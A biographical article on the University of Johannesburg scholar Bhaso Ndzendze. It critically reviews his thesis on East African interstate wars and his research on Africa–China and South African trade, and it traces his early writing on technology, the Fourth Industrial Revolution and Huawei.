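# Bhaso Ndzendze: career, research and the path to writing on artificial intelligence

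## Education, doctorate and university posts

Bhaso Ndzendze is a South African scholar of international relations at the University of Johannesburg (UJ). In 2021, at the age of 25, he became head of its Department of Politics and International Relations. His research deals mainly with African wars, Africa's relations with China and South African trade. He has also written two books on artificial intelligence in world politics with the AI engineer Tshilidzi Marwala, the first of which came out while Marwala was the university's vice-chancellor. By September 2026, Ndzendze was a professor and ran the university's Division of Global Engagement, which manages its foreign partnerships.

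### Wits and the Centre for Africa-China Studies

Ndzendze comes from the Mthatha area of the Eastern Cape and studied at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) in Johannesburg, where psychology was one of his three majors. He wrote a book, *The Continent We Construct*, in his first year there, and it was published in his second. This account of the book, like most public information about this period, comes from a single interview that Joe Makhafola conducted for the magazine *Leadership* shortly after the 2021 appointment. Makhafola, who had studied under two of Ndzendze's senior colleagues, writes warmly about him and ends with the wish that people like Ndzendze should lead Africa. Much of the detail is Ndzendze's own recollection, and at least one remark seems exaggerated. He said he had been publishing books for "almost a decade", but he was 25 and had started as an undergraduate.

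Ndzendze once sent a manuscript to as many publishers as he could find in the Yellow Pages, but none accepted it. He then turned to writing opinion articles for the *Sunday Times* and the *Sunday Independent*, among others. After coming third in a national essay competition, he did freelance work for the South Korean embassy, and he was later offered a job as a research associate at Singapore International Enterprise.

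He never took it up, because UJ's Confucius Institute offered him a research post first. Confucius Institutes are centres for Chinese language and culture that universities abroad run with Chinese partners and funding. He got the job because of his honours thesis, a research essay written in the optional extra year after a South African bachelor's degree. The institute thought the thesis rigorous and innovative, according to Makhafola, who gives neither its title nor its subject. Makhafola dates Ndzendze's first link with UJ to 2017.

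At the institute, Ndzendze "effectively co-founded" the Centre for Africa-China Studies (CACS), in Makhafola's phrase, and became its research director within a year. "Effectively" may mean that he did much of the founding work without the title of founder. UJ confirmed the research directorship when it announced his later appointment in *UJ's Dr Bhaso Ndzendze named one of the youngest Political Science HODs*, but it did not mention any part in the founding, so only the interview supports that claim.

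CACS is UJ's research centre for Africa's political and economic dealings with China. Its director, David Monyae, was Ndzendze's superior, and the two later co-edited a book on the BRICS, the grouping that Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa formed. They also designed a course on the political economy of Africa–China relations. The course led Ndzendze into the teaching department, which he joined as a junior lecturer in 2019. That year the *Mail & Guardian*, a South African weekly, put him on its list of 200 notable young people. In *Bhaso Ndzendze*, an old profile from the South African Institute of International Affairs, a Johannesburg think tank, he is research director of CACS and also lectures to postgraduates on China and on technology.

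### The doctoral thesis

During these years Ndzendze was also writing a doctorate at Wits, *Explaining East Africa's interstate wars, 1977-2000: towards a typological theory?*, which he completed in 2020. International relations (IR) theory consists of competing general explanations of why states fight, trade and cooperate. Ndzendze took three of these explanations, developed by scholars who mostly had other parts of the world in mind, and asked how well each accounted for three African wars.

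The democratic peace thesis is the claim that democracies rarely or never go to war with one another. One common argument is that voters bear a war's deaths and taxes and can remove the leader who started it. Researchers in the same tradition also study dictators, who are more likely to lose power after losing a war.

According to the theory of economic interdependence, states that trade heavily with each other have less reason to fight. The theory is based on opportunity cost, meaning what a government gives up when it chooses one course over another. A government that attacks a major customer loses that country's business, a deterrent that is missing between neighbours that hardly trade.

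Hegemonic stability theory is the claim that one dominant power keeps peace and open trade in the system it leads. Its usual examples are Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945. Ndzendze applied the theory to a single region, East Africa, with Kenya as the state that might have kept order there.

The three wars Ndzendze studied each began with an invasion. In July 1977, Siad Barre of Somalia sent his army into south-eastern Ethiopia, starting the Ogaden War. In October 1978, Idi Amin's Ugandan troops crossed the Kagera River into north-western Tanzania. In 1998, President Isaias Afwerki of Eritrea ordered his army to take land around Badme, on the Ethiopian border, and the fighting lasted until 2000. Ndzendze still works on these wars. He described how they began in his inaugural lecture, which UJ reported in *African states are still worth fighting for, political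 model shows*, and they are the case studies in his book *Interstate Wars in Africa*, which Bloomsbury is due to publish in January 2027.

He used economic and military statistics, archival material, journal articles and political histories from the time as evidence. He also interviewed former mediators, government officials and specialists on the region's societies and economies. He took each theory in turn and searched the years before each war for the conditions under which that theory predicts fighting: how the governments held power, how much the two sides traded, and whether Kenya was strong enough to restrain them.

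Ndzendze found mixed support for democratic peace theory and called its causal relevance "imperfect". Somalia and Uganda seemed to him consistent with the finding that authoritarian rulers who lose wars tend to lose power. Uganda fits this finding well, since Tanzanian forces and Ugandan exiles drove Amin out in 1979. Somalia fits less well because Barre stayed in power after his defeat, until 1991. Eritrea does not fit, since Afwerki is still president.

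Such rulers have a great deal to lose, and Ndzendze argued that the earlier literature had missed a reason they attacked anyway, which he named the "institutional legitimacy-information asymmetry problem". Governments of different kinds are bad at judging how secure a neighbouring government is, because its rulers know how much support they really have and outsiders do not. A president who believes the neighbouring regime is about to collapse will expect an easy victory. This is the most original idea in the thesis and the one he has built on since.

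This part is also the furthest from the democratic peace as most scholars use the term. None of the six governments that fought these wars was a democracy by the usual measures, so the wars cannot count against the claim that democracies do not fight each other, and they give it only very weak support. Ndzendze could use them to study a related question, which was how undemocratic governments differ in their readiness to attack.

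Somalia's exports made up a very small part of its economy and were falling before the war. Ethiopia's share of them peaked at 0.018 per cent in 1975, so Barre had practically no trade with Ethiopia to lose. Trade between Uganda and Tanzania grew slowly after independence, then declined after Amin seized power in 1971. Ndzendze also noted that Tanzanians preferred Western and Tanzanian goods to those from elsewhere in East Africa. He argued that theorists of interdependence should treat a population as consumers, whose choices decide how much two countries trade, as well as an audience that judges its leaders.

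Eritrea and Ethiopia are the hardest case for the theory because the two had been closely tied. Eritrea was part of Ethiopia until the early 1990s and kept using the Ethiopian birr until it introduced its own currency, the nakfa, in 1997. Ndzendze found that the nakfa made trade between them virtually impossible. Local governments had managed the border until then, but the new currency made the movement of goods across it a matter of dispute between the two states. Ethiopia was meanwhile shifting its exports from the Eritrean ports of Massawa and Assab to Djibouti, so that it would lose less by retaliating against Eritrea. Eritrea had found other export markets, though the total value of its exports was falling.

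This is the thesis's best-developed argument, since readers can check its sequence of steps against dates. But cause and effect are hard to separate, because governments that have fallen out tend to stop trading. Amin's coup soured relations between Uganda and Tanzania, and the quarrel could have caused both the drop in trade and the war seven years later. Low trade would then be only a symptom of hostility, while the theory requires it to help cause war.

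To apply hegemonic stability theory, Ndzendze compared military budgets. Kenya's was low, while those of the states that went to war were growing. He considered this consistent with the theory and thought it explained why Kenya could do so little to contain the wars once they had begun. He did find one instance of Kenyan influence. Somalia claimed Kenya's Northern Frontier District, and because Kenya pressed the matter, the United States limited its arms supplies to Somalia, since the weapons might have been used against Kenya. Yet this episode fits the theory poorly, because Kenya had to ask a superpower to restrain its neighbour, which a hegemon would be expected to do itself.

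Ndzendze concluded that all three theories were causally relevant and proposed joining them in a typological theory. In case-study research, a typological theory sorts cases by their combination of causes and states which outcome each combination should produce. His version places the type of government, the level of trade and the weakness of the regional power in a sequence leading to war.

If all three conditions were present before every war, nobody can tell from the wars alone which condition caused them, or whether any of the three was necessary. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight possible combinations, and Ndzendze's wars all have the same or nearly the same one. Every case is also a war. Methodologists call this selecting on the dependent variable, because the researcher has picked cases by their outcome and has none with the opposite outcome for comparison. Many African neighbours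 in the same decades had authoritarian governments, little mutual trade and no strong power nearby, and most of them stayed at peace. Studying why they did would properly test the typology.

Wars between African states are so rare that there are hardly any more cases to study. In his 2026 lecture, Ndzendze spoke of three conventionally defined interstate wars in the continent's history. On that count he had studied all of them, though some lists add others, such as the fighting between Libya and Chad in the 1980s. Even three cases can provide evidence against a theory. If Somalia had invaded its best customer, that would have counted against the interdependence argument. Studying a few wars closely is also a good way to find a mechanism that nobody had thought to measure, which is how the idea about misjudged neighbours came about. With so few cases, the question mark in the subtitle seems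 appropriate.

### Head of department, vice-dean, professor

After Ndzendze finished his doctorate, UJ promoted him to senior lecturer in October 2020 and gave him a full-time place in the department. (Makhafola is the source for that month and for the year of his junior lectureship.) On 1 June 2021 he succeeded Suzy Graham as head. Most of his staff were well senior to him, and nearly all were professors. One of them, the political commentator Mcebisi Ndletyana, told Makhafola that colleagues had put Ndzendze forward because they found him smart, hard-working and pleasant, and that they had not realised they were making history.

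The University of Johannesburg (UJ) called Ndzendze its youngest head of department and "amongst the youngest" in the country. The Wits student newspaper, Wits Vuvuzela, went further in *University of Johannesburg appoints its youngest ever head of department* (2021) and suggested that he was arguably the youngest in South Africa. UJ can check the first claim against its staff records, but nobody seems to have published the comparison needed to check the national claim, so the hedges in both versions are worth keeping. The praise in the university's announcement came from Marwala, who was by then Ndzendze's co-author as well as his vice-chancellor.

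As head, he wanted students to publish early, arguing that employers learn more from a publication than from a list of degrees. He had already written a 215-page dictionary of international relations terms to give to his students for free. The University of Johannesburg also lists him on its departmental *Research* page as editor of a working paper series, whose first issues covered the Kenyan–Ethiopian borderlands and secession movements in West Africa and Cameroon. He told Makhafola that his most pressing goal was a research unit on digital policy, and he went on to lead the 4IR and Digital Policy Research Unit (4DPRU).

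His next steps are harder to date because the university's staff pages are undated. The faculty's *Staff* page lists him as vice-dean for internationalisation, one of the deputies to the dean of humanities. His own University of Johannesburg page, *Prof Bhaso Ndzendze*, lists him as associate professor, vice-dean, head of department and lead researcher of the 4DPRU at the same time. His work as vice-dean included travel. In June 2025 the faculty and the Division of Global Engagement took 45 students on a 3,000-kilometre bus journey through Zimbabwe and Zambia, which UJ described in *Africa by Bus 2025* (2025). In Lusaka, Ndzendze gave the students a talk, with data, on the progress of the African Continental Free Trade Area.

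UJ recorded on the same staff page that he had a rating from the National Research Foundation, the state funding agency, which grades researchers by peer review of their recent work. He was deputy editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Contemporary African Studies* and sat on the advisory council of the Council for the Advancement of the South African Constitution, a civil-society body. His courses were close to the subject of his thesis, and included a second-year module on Africa's border conflicts and a third-year module on coups and the role of soldiers in politics.

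He has held two outside fellowships. One was at the African Centre for the Study of the United States at Wits, according to *Bhaso Ndzendze*, a Good Governance Africa profile from his time as senior lecturer. The other is a non-resident fellowship at APRI, a Berlin think tank on African policy, where he works on digital policy, the BRICS and Africa–China relations.

Several of these online profiles still list titles that Ndzendze no longer holds. In *Bhaso Ndzendze*, one of the later profiles, the think tank APRI writes that he "has served as" vice-dean and head of department, which suggests that he had left both posts but could also mean that he still held them. The University of Johannesburg names Fritz Nganje as head of department in a job advertisement with a closing date of 5 July 2026, *Associate Professor (Faculty of Humanities Department of Politics)*, so Ndzendze had left that post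 by the middle of 2026.

He was still vice-dean on 29 October 2025, when he closed the faculty's twentieth-anniversary event, according to the University of Johannesburg's report *Faculty of Humanities marks 20 years of global impact and innovation*. On 8 September 2026 he gave his inaugural lecture, a public address that South African universities usually hold to mark a full professorship. In its report of the lecture, the university called him Professor and Senior Director of the Division of Global Engagement.

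Those are the two posts he certainly holds in late 2026, and the university is the only source for both. The division receives foreign delegations, arranges partnerships and runs study abroad. Ylva Rodny-Gumede was its senior director in February 2025, according to the University of Johannesburg's *Quarterly Divisional Highlights April 2025* (2025), so Ndzendze is new to the job. He probably still leads the 4DPRU. APRI's profile of him lists this as a current role and the headship as a past one, though UJ did not mention the unit when it reported his lecture.

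## Research on China–Africa relations, South African foreign policy and African wars

Most of Ndzendze's other research uses evidence similar to that in his doctoral thesis. He compares African countries' annual trade figures with each country's type of government or with the date of a political decision.

### Why African governments left Taiwan

Since 1949 both the People's Republic in Beijing and the Republic of China on Taiwan have claimed to be the lawful government of China. Beijing refuses diplomatic relations with any state that recognises Taiwan, so African governments have to choose. Between 2003 and 2018 Liberia, Chad, Senegal, Malawi, Gambia, São Tomé and Príncipe and Burkina Faso switched recognition from Taiwan to Beijing, and no African government switched in the other direction.

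Ndzendze first looked for an explanation in his Wits thesis, *An opportunity cost Analysis of the Africa-One China Nexus, 2001-2016* (2018). A government that recognised Taiwan gave up trade, aid and investment from China's much larger economy. It also could not fully take part in the Forum on China–Africa Cooperation, through which Beijing has offered loans and trade concessions since 2000. But every ally of Taiwan faced that cost, and some accepted it for decades.

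In 2015, the political scientists Timothy Rich and Vasabjit Banerjee published a comparison of African governments with Taiwan on the Polity scale, which runs from full autocracy to full democracy. After 1991, an African state with the same score as Taiwan had a 3.3 per cent chance of recognising it, and one 19 points away had a 10.3 per cent chance. Taiwan was by then becoming a democracy, so the distant states were mostly autocracies. Rich and Banerjee did not explain the pattern. Ndzendze tried to in *Domestic Audiences and Economic Opportunity Cost* (2021) and in a version for the website E-International Relations. But Rich and Banerjee had also found the pattern while Taiwan was still a dictatorship, when the most distant states would have been democracies, so their result supports his argument only for the later period.

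His explanation is electoral accountability. Having no relations with China hurts the whole population, for example when farmers cannot sell their crops and roads are not built. A ruler who does not need votes can ignore this more easily than an elected president, whose rivals can promise to do better. Ndzendze therefore expected new democracies to switch soon after they democratised, and other governments to switch when an election was near, in the hope that more trade would bring more votes.

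Malawi is an example of how this should work. Its first president, Hastings Banda, recognised Taiwan in 1966. President Bingu wa Mutharika won only 36 per cent of the vote in 2004 and was up for re-election in 2009. His government established relations with Beijing at the end of 2007 and announced them in January 2008. After visiting China, he told Malawians that it would help take them "from poverty to riches", and in May 2009 he won with 66 per cent.

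Ndzendze's earlier paper, *Realpolitik in the Africa* (2019), compared Malawi's exports before and after its diplomatic switch from Taiwan to China. Before 2008, Taiwan's annual purchases from Malawi exceeded China's by an average of US$18.8 million. China bought US$8.1 million of Malawian goods in 2008 and overtook Taiwan the next year, and its purchases peaked at US$47 million in 2011. Ndzendze gives about US$243 million as China's yearly purchases from 2009 to 2016, but given that peak, the figure must be the total for the period.

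These sums are small for a country whose total foreign trade was worth about US$3.2 billion. By 2016 China was also selling Malawi nearly nine times as much as it bought. Exports of US$8 million in 2008 can hardly have decided an election the following May, when the economy was growing by 8 per cent. Chinese aid and building projects might have won votes, but Ndzendze left them out by measuring opportunity cost in exports. He also wrongly credits the 2009 victory to the United Democratic Front, which backed Mutharika's opponent. The comparison still works for Mutharika himself, who was the party's candidate in 2004.

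Malawi's earlier history is a bigger problem for the argument. Malawians chose multiparty democracy in 1993, in a referendum that Taiwan funded. Their next president, Bakili Muluzi, kept ties with Taiwan and visited Taipei in 1995. Elected governments stayed with Taiwan for more than a decade. Ndzendze avoids the difficulty by counting only countries that democratised in the 2000s or later as new democracies.

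Even among those, the dates fit badly. Liberia switched in 2003 under a provisional government, two years before it held elections. Gambia switched in March 2016 under the dictator Yahya Jammeh, who lost an election that December. Only Burkina Faso had a newly elected government when it switched. Ndzendze also links Chad's switch in 2006 to a slight rise in President Idriss Déby's vote that year, but Chad voted in May and switched in August. Déby said he switched because China had been blocking Chad's complaints at the United Nations about mercenaries from a neighbouring country. Chad's exports to China fell from 2006 to 2008 and reached almost US$496 million only in 2010.

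eSwatini is the best evidence for Ndzendze's argument. It is still Taiwan's only African partner, according to the Lowy Institute's *China's influence in Africa is no longer just economic*, and Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, visited in May 2026. King Mswati III rules by decree, and in *Taiwan's Diplomatic Setback* the Australian Institute of International Affairs expects him to keep the alliance for as long as he wants it. But eSwatini also depends heavily on South Africa, and this dependence gives it some protection from Chinese pressure, so the monarchy may not be the only reason the alliance has lasted.

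China's economic weight explains most of the switches without reference to elections, and accountability is a plausible additional reason in Malawi and Burkina Faso. The University of Johannesburg therefore overstates this work on his staff page when it calls it "a discovery of the determinants" of the switches.

### Whether China's gains are other exporters' losses

Ndzendze used trade figures to test whether outside powers competing for business in Africa are fighting over a fixed market, in which each can grow only at another's expense. Journalists and scholars often call this competition a "new scramble for Africa", after the European conquests of the late nineteenth century.

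*Is there a reverse correlation in growth of Japanese and Chinese exports* (2019) examines two products for each of three countries: South Africa, Kenya and Uganda. Each country had bought its two products mainly from Japan in 2007, and China had since sold more of them. For every year from 2007 to 2017, Ndzendze recorded whether Chinese and Japanese sales moved in the same or opposite directions. If China was taking Japan's customers, Japanese sales should have fallen whenever Chinese sales rose.

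Ndzendze compared Chinese and Japanese exports of six products over eleven years, for a total of 66 observations. The two countries' sales moved in the same direction in 35 of them and in opposite directions in 24. China gained while Japan lost in 5 of the 22 observations for South Africa and 6 of the 22 for Kenya. In Uganda, the opposite movements mostly favoured Japan, which gained while China lost in 7 of 22 observations. Ndzendze concluded that there was no general zero-sum contest and that the two countries' exports had "no direct impact on one another".

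The figures rule out the extreme claim that every Chinese gain is a Japanese loss, but they cannot show that there was no impact. Tossing a coin 59 times would give a split at least as uneven as 35 to 24 about one time in five. More importantly, a growing market can hide displacement. Suppose Kenya buys 100 machines, 60 from Japan and 40 from China, and some years later buys 200, 70 from Japan and 130 from China. Both exporters' sales have grown, so the test counts them as moving together, but Japan's share has fallen from 60 to 35 per cent, and it might have sold far more if China had stayed away. A recession has a similar effect because it reduces both countries' sales at once. Market shares would have been a better measure.

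A scramble can also be over things other than exports to Africa, such as the continent's minerals. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Beyond the Supply Chain* (2026) describes China as trying to influence the whole route minerals take from African mines to world markets, including the ports. Countries could compete intensely for that influence even while all their exports to Africa kept rising.

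Ndzendze's results for Europe were less clear-cut. In *Inversely Correlated* (2020) he compared Chinese and European Union (EU) exports to South Africa from 2007 to 2018. China had supplanted South Africa's other leading suppliers, but not the EU overall. Its exports were growing faster than the EU's, however, and it had overtaken the EU in some products that South Africa used to buy mainly from Europe, where it may well have displaced European sellers. His staff page nevertheless cites the lack of inverse correlations with the EU, Japan and the United States as evidence that there is no scramble in economic terms.

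He looked at competition from the African side in *Turning Crisis into Opportunity* (2020), a paper for the South African Institute of International Affairs. In 2018 China put tariffs on American farm goods in retaliation for American tariffs, and some analysts expected African farmers to fill the gap. Ndzendze compared China's imports of fruit and nuts from three regions, in billions of US dollars:

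| Region | 2016 | 2017 | 2019 | Growth 2017–2019 | Growth 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0.201 | 0.352 | 0.518 | 47% | 158% |
| Asia | 2.801 | 2.983 | 5.822 | 95% | 108% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1.553 | 1.394 | 2.781 | 99% | 79% |

He gave somewhat lower growth rates, of 43, 79 and 84 per cent, because he added the two yearly rates instead of compounding them. The order of the regions is the same either way, and he concluded that Africa had largely missed its chance. The order changes if the comparison starts in 2016, because African sales had jumped by 75 per cent in the year before the trade war. The dollar figures support his conclusion better, since Asia added US$2.8 billion in sales between 2017 and 2019 and Africa added less than US$0.2 billion.

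The comparison includes fruit and nuts, a small part of what China bought from American farmers, but omits soybeans, the largest item. Ndzendze also looked at tobacco, another product that China had made more expensive to buy from the United States. Southern Africa's tobacco exports to China fell from US$670 million in 2017 to US$644 million in 2019. He warned that "correlation is not causation", but a few lines later called the trade war a major factor in other regions' growth.

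He returned to the subject in *SA at a crossroads as US-China trade war creates opportunity* (2024), an article for the *Daily Maverick*. China has since opened its market to more African products, approving Zimbabwean blueberries, Gambian groundnuts and cashews, and Ethiopian soybean meal for the first time in 2025, as Bloomberg reported in *African Farmers See Opportunity in Trump's Global Trade Chaos* (2025). These approvals suggest that African farmers gained so little earlier partly because China did not yet admit their crops, so tariffs on American crops could not help them.

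### South Africa and its partners

Ndzendze brought the export studies together in *The Political Economy of Sino–South African Trade and Regional Competition* (2022). He compared South Africa's trade with China to its trade with India, Japan, Taiwan and the United States, all of which have tense relations with Beijing. The chapters *Japan* (2022) and *The European Union* repeat the results of the earlier articles. In the chapter *India*, he asked why South Africa's exports to India lagged behind its exports to China between 2001 and 2017. Exports to India started lower, grew more slowly and grew in fewer years.

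Tinuade Ojo, a colleague at UJ, reviewed the book in *The Political Economy of Sino-South African Trade* (2022). She took its main finding to be that competitors could grow together in the South African market, and she praised its detailed treatment of competition among Asian states. She thought its main weakness was that it covered only South Africa, and she wanted more on the trade balance and technology transfer. Her point about the balance is a good one, because growing trade alone does not show how much South Africa gains. South Africa sells China mostly raw materials and buys manufactured goods, and the Institute for Security Studies' *South Africa's trade deficit dilemma with China* (2025) describes a persistent imbalance in China's favour.

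In 2021 Ndzendze told Makhafola that China would pass the 27 EU states combined as South Africa's trading partner within the decade. Whether it already has depends on the statistics used. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright wrote in 2024 that China had overtaken the EU the year before. But the Institute for Security Studies puts South Africa's trade with China in 2023 at US$34.2 billion, about 15 per cent of the total goods trade the European Commission reports for the country. The EU's share has usually been around a fifth. Chinese customs record more than US$50 billion in trade with South Africa, and by that measure the law firm could be right.

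By South Africa's own figures, the prediction had therefore not come true by 2023, though it still has several years to do so. South African exports to Europe have also grown. Between 2017 and 2024, exports to the Netherlands rose by 110 per cent and those to Germany and Belgium by 60 to 65 per cent each, according to the Daily Maverick's *South Africa's trade with European Union flourishing as US relations tank* (2025). These figures are in rand and apparently not adjusted for inflation. Ndzendze's forecast in the 2020 article was narrower and safer, because it concerned only exports to South Africa, where China is strongest, and gave China "little over a decade".

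He and Monyae edited *The BRICS Order* (2021), a book on whether the group challenges the Western-led order or complements it. Ndzendze wrote chapters on home-grown routes to democracy and on tensions between China and India. In an article from the same year, he pointed out how unequal the members are. In 2018, China received US$203 billion of foreign direct investment and South Africa received US$5.5 billion.

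That article, *South Africa-Russia Trade Relations in the Mbeki-Putin Years, 1999-2008* (2021), examined two BRICS members before the group existed. The Soviet Union had been the main foreign supporter of the African National Congress while the party was in exile. Dependency theory holds that economic ties to richer states keep poorer ones subordinate, so it would predict lopsided trade in Russia's favour once the party governed South Africa. Ndzendze used trade data and interviews with policymakers to see whether this had happened.

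He found that South Africa sold Russia US$1.492 billion of goods over the ten years and bought US$1.466 billion, which left it a small surplus. Under President Jacob Zuma the surplus grew to more than US$2 billion, but Russia usually had a larger share of South Africa's imports than South Africa had of Russia's. Ndzendze concluded that market share and the trade balance can give different pictures of dependence. His details on products are better evidence against the theory, which expects the poorer country to supply the raw materials. In 2006 South Africa was selling Russia engines, machinery and fruit and buying mainly nickel-group minerals. However, neither country ever provided more than 0.74 per cent of the other's imports, so neither had much trade to depend on.

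Ndzendze and Zimkhitha Manyana then asked in *A Differentiated Courtship* (2022) whether Russia trades more with some types of government than with others. They sorted 16 southern African states into democracies, authoritarian regimes and hybrid regimes, which mix features of both, and added up Russia's sales to each group from 2012 to 2019. Democracies, which had 58 per cent of the region's economic output, took 56 per cent of Russia's exports to the region and 54 per cent of its arms sales there. Authoritarian states took 40 per cent of the arms, mainly because of Angola.

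Ndzendze and Manyana saw a "differentiated courtship" in these numbers, but they differ from each group's economic weight by only a few percentage points, and one large Angolan order could account for that. The growth rates differ more, with Russian trade rising by 369 per cent with the authoritarian group and 231 per cent with democracies. (Their slides give the authoritarian group's starting figure as US$12 million, but a 369 per cent rise requires US$72 million.) Russia's security business has since grown mostly further north. The Institute for Security Studies finds southern Africa much less open to such deals, probably because its governments are less afraid of being overthrown.

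Ndzendze has also commented on South Africa's own diplomacy. Ndlovu and Ndzendze (2025) published a five-page comment in the journal *The Round Table* on the country's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. South Africa hosted the leaders' summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, the first held in Africa. Chatham House's *South Africa's G20 presidency demonstrates the challenge of inclusion* (2025) explained that American opposition undermined the meeting.

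### African wars and territorial disputes

In his forthcoming book, *Interstate Wars in Africa*, Ndzendze applies a new theory to the three wars he studied in his thesis. He starts from the work of Errol Henderson, a political scientist who tried to explain why African states so rarely invade each other. In the democratic peace argument, voters restrain their leaders, but Henderson argued that many African dictators avoid war because they are unpopular. They need the army to control their own people, and they could lose power, and often their lives, after a defeat abroad. He called this "inverted legitimacy". He argued that such rulers weaken their neighbours by arming rebels there, which he called "neopatrimonial balancing". This would explain why Africa has had many civil wars and few wars between states.

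The dictators Barre, Amin and Afwerki each invaded a neighbour. Ndzendze's amendment, "Varieties of Inverted Legitimacy", is that the most closed dictatorships are the most likely to attack. According to the University of Johannesburg's report of his inaugural lecture, his reasons are that ministers and officers in such states do not argue with the president, that censorship cuts the government off from foreign media coverage of its neighbours, and that a failing economy gives the ruler a motive to distract the public. Such a ruler is especially likely to underestimate the strength of a neighbouring regime, which is the mistake described in the thesis.

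This improves on the thesis, in which he did not say which governments misjudge their neighbours most. The theory now makes a prediction that other researchers can check if they have a measure of how closed each regime was before any war began. He did not provide one for Eritrea in his lecture. He pointed out that its parliament has not met for nearly 25 years, but it was still meeting when the war with Ethiopia began in 1998. Researchers would also need the peaceful cases that the thesis lacked, such as Equatorial Guinea under the very closed dictatorship of Francisco Macías Nguema in the 1970s.

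Ndzendze also argues in the book that outside powers had little or no influence on the outbreak of the three wars, even during the Cold War, and that rivalry between African states was the main cause. Outside powers did affect how one of the wars ended, as Soviet arms and Cuban troops helped Ethiopia drive the Somali army out of the Ogaden.

His most unusual evidence comes from national anthems. Among African states whose anthems mention war between states, 75 per cent have been in interstate conflicts, compared with 54.05 per cent of the others. In all three wars he studies, a state with such an anthem attacked one without. The 54.05 per cent figure matches 20 of 37 states, which would leave only about sixteen with such anthems, so the gap amounts to three or four countries. An anthem may also mention war because the country has already fought one, so it could be a result of conflict rather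 than a sign of future conflict.

Ndzendze estimates that the three wars cost US$50 billion in destruction and lost growth, although some of the disputed land had neither good soil nor known minerals. On his staff page, he says his main research question is what territorial disputes mean for Africa's trade, and he lists five questions that he and his students are working on between 2020 and 2030. One is how disputes between African states affect the African Continental Free Trade Area. The others concern the effect of Asian disputes on world trade; South Africa's economic and foreign policy; infrastructure and internet cables; and the place of territorial disputes in international relations theory.

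He has already written about one of the Asian disputes, tracing China's territorial assertiveness to its loss of Mongolia in 1912 and its failure to recover Shandong in 1919. He is preparing another book, about African states that ruled or occupied their neighbours. By his count, about 11 per cent of African countries, including Eritrea, South Sudan and Western Sahara, were colonised by a country they still border.

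## How he came to write on technology and AI

The earliest dated signs of Ndzendze's interest in technology are two articles from 2020. Both concern Google, and neither is about AI.

In *Googling the US Electoral Cycle, 2004-2016* (2020), he looked at how often South Africans searched for the main American presidential candidates in four election years. He used Google Trends, a free service that scores a search's popularity from 0 to 100 but doesn't give the number of searches. He followed each candidate's score from January to December, compared it with the worldwide score and ranked the South African provinces.

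In all four years, the candidate South Africans searched for most won the election. They looked up George W. Bush more than John Kerry for most of 2004, Barack Obama far more than his opponents in 2008 and 2012, and Donald Trump more than Hillary Clinton throughout 2016. Ndzendze warned that he was not proposing a causal link and only wanted to generate hypotheses for later work.

The pattern could easily be chance. Random guesses between two candidates would be right four times in a row one time in sixteen. Bush in 2004 and Obama in 2012 were also sitting presidents, whom people look up anyway, and the yearly figures include the weeks after the vote, when people search for the winner. Searching for a candidate also does not mean supporting him. Ndzendze quoted the South African editor Ferial Haffajee, who said in 2016 that people in South Africa were incredulous about Trump's campaign. He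 mainly used technology as a research tool in this study, though he ended by asking whether Google's popularity abroad was a sign of American dominance.

### Huawei and the trade war

His trade research led more directly to *Huawei-Google clash is an opportunity for African search engines*, which he wrote for the *Daily Maverick* in July 2020. In May 2019 the American government had stopped American companies from supplying Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, so its new phones could no longer come with Google's apps. (Ndzendze attributes this to President Trump's executive order of 15 May. That order restricted what Americans could buy from foreign adversaries, and it was a separate Commerce Department listing that cut Huawei off.)

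Huawei now needed another search engine for its phones. Ndzendze proposed that African developers build search engines and that African governments approach Huawei about using them. Nearly a third of South Africa's smartphones were Huawei devices, and Google handled 97.74 per cent of the country's searches. To show how much a default setting is worth, he cited the US$9 billion that Google paid Apple in 2017 to be the search engine on its devices. Africans would also own the data from their searches, which local advertisers, mapping services and researchers could use.

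He accepted that small developers could not do this without large companies and governments behind them, and noted that Huawei was already talking to the Russian search company Yandex and to Indian firms. He also complained that African governments had spent the trade war voicing support for China instead of selling it more farm goods. He was applying to technology the argument of his trade-war export study from the same year, that when two large powers quarrel and a gap opens in a market, African governments are slow to fill it.

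No African search engine seems to have taken the place he had in mind. Huawei promoted its own, Petal Search, and Google kept most of the South African market. The opportunity also shrank because further American restrictions from 2020 cut Huawei off from advanced chips and its phone sales outside China collapsed. Ndzendze could not have foreseen all of that, but he also did not estimate the cost of building and maintaining a web index, and that cost is the main reason so few companies compete with Google.

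### The Fourth Industrial Revolution at UJ

When the Huawei article came out, Ndzendze was already teaching a postgraduate course, Technology Dynamics in International Relations. By then, UJ had made technology central to its public image under the label "Fourth Industrial Revolution" (4IR), which refers to the economic change brought by AI, robotics, connected devices and related technologies. In this scheme, the first three revolutions were those of steam, electricity and computers. Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, popularised the term, and South Africa's government adopted it. President Cyril Ramaphosa set up a commission on the 4IR with Marwala as his deputy. Marwala (2019) mentions this role in an article for the World Intellectual Property Organization.

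Some South Africans objected, including the communications policy researcher Alison Gillwald. In *SA must be wary of big promises made about 4IR* (2019), she argued that the government was moving money and attention to the 4IR from less exciting but essential measures, such as giving more people fair access to the digital economy. The University of Johannesburg was enthusiastic about the 4IR, and in its *Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2021) it invited companies and public bodies to develop their research and strategy with the university. It still called itself an AI and 4IR hub in late 2025, in a special issue of its *UJ Insight* (2025) that included a roadmap to 2035.

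A young lecturer at this university, whose vice-chancellor was an AI engineer, had good reasons to write about technology. This probably partly explains Ndzendze's move, but it is an inference from the setting, since he did not tell Makhafola why he had taken up the subject. Makhafola says the technology course came from Ndzendze's first book with Marwala, which appeared in 2021, but Ndzendze was teaching the course at least several months before the book came out. The book may have grown out of the course, or he may have been working on both together.

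He and Marwala were also writing newspaper articles together. One of these, *Global inequality and opportunity in the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, is undated but must be from 2019 or 2020, because they describe the presidential commission as still preparing its recommendations. It is about the "Matthew effect", the tendency of those who have an advantage to gain more. Sociologists have used the term since the 1960s, and Ndzendze and Marwala call the effect widely acknowledged, although Makhafola credits Ndzendze with developing the idea.

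They argued that the effect could apply to whole countries. Foreign companies invest where they find good technology and skilled workers, which brings in more technology. Countries without skilled labour mostly pick up simple techniques from foreign firms, so they fall further behind. Eight of the ten largest technology companies they listed were American. Only a few countries, such as Japan, South Korea and Singapore, had ever caught up after starting late.

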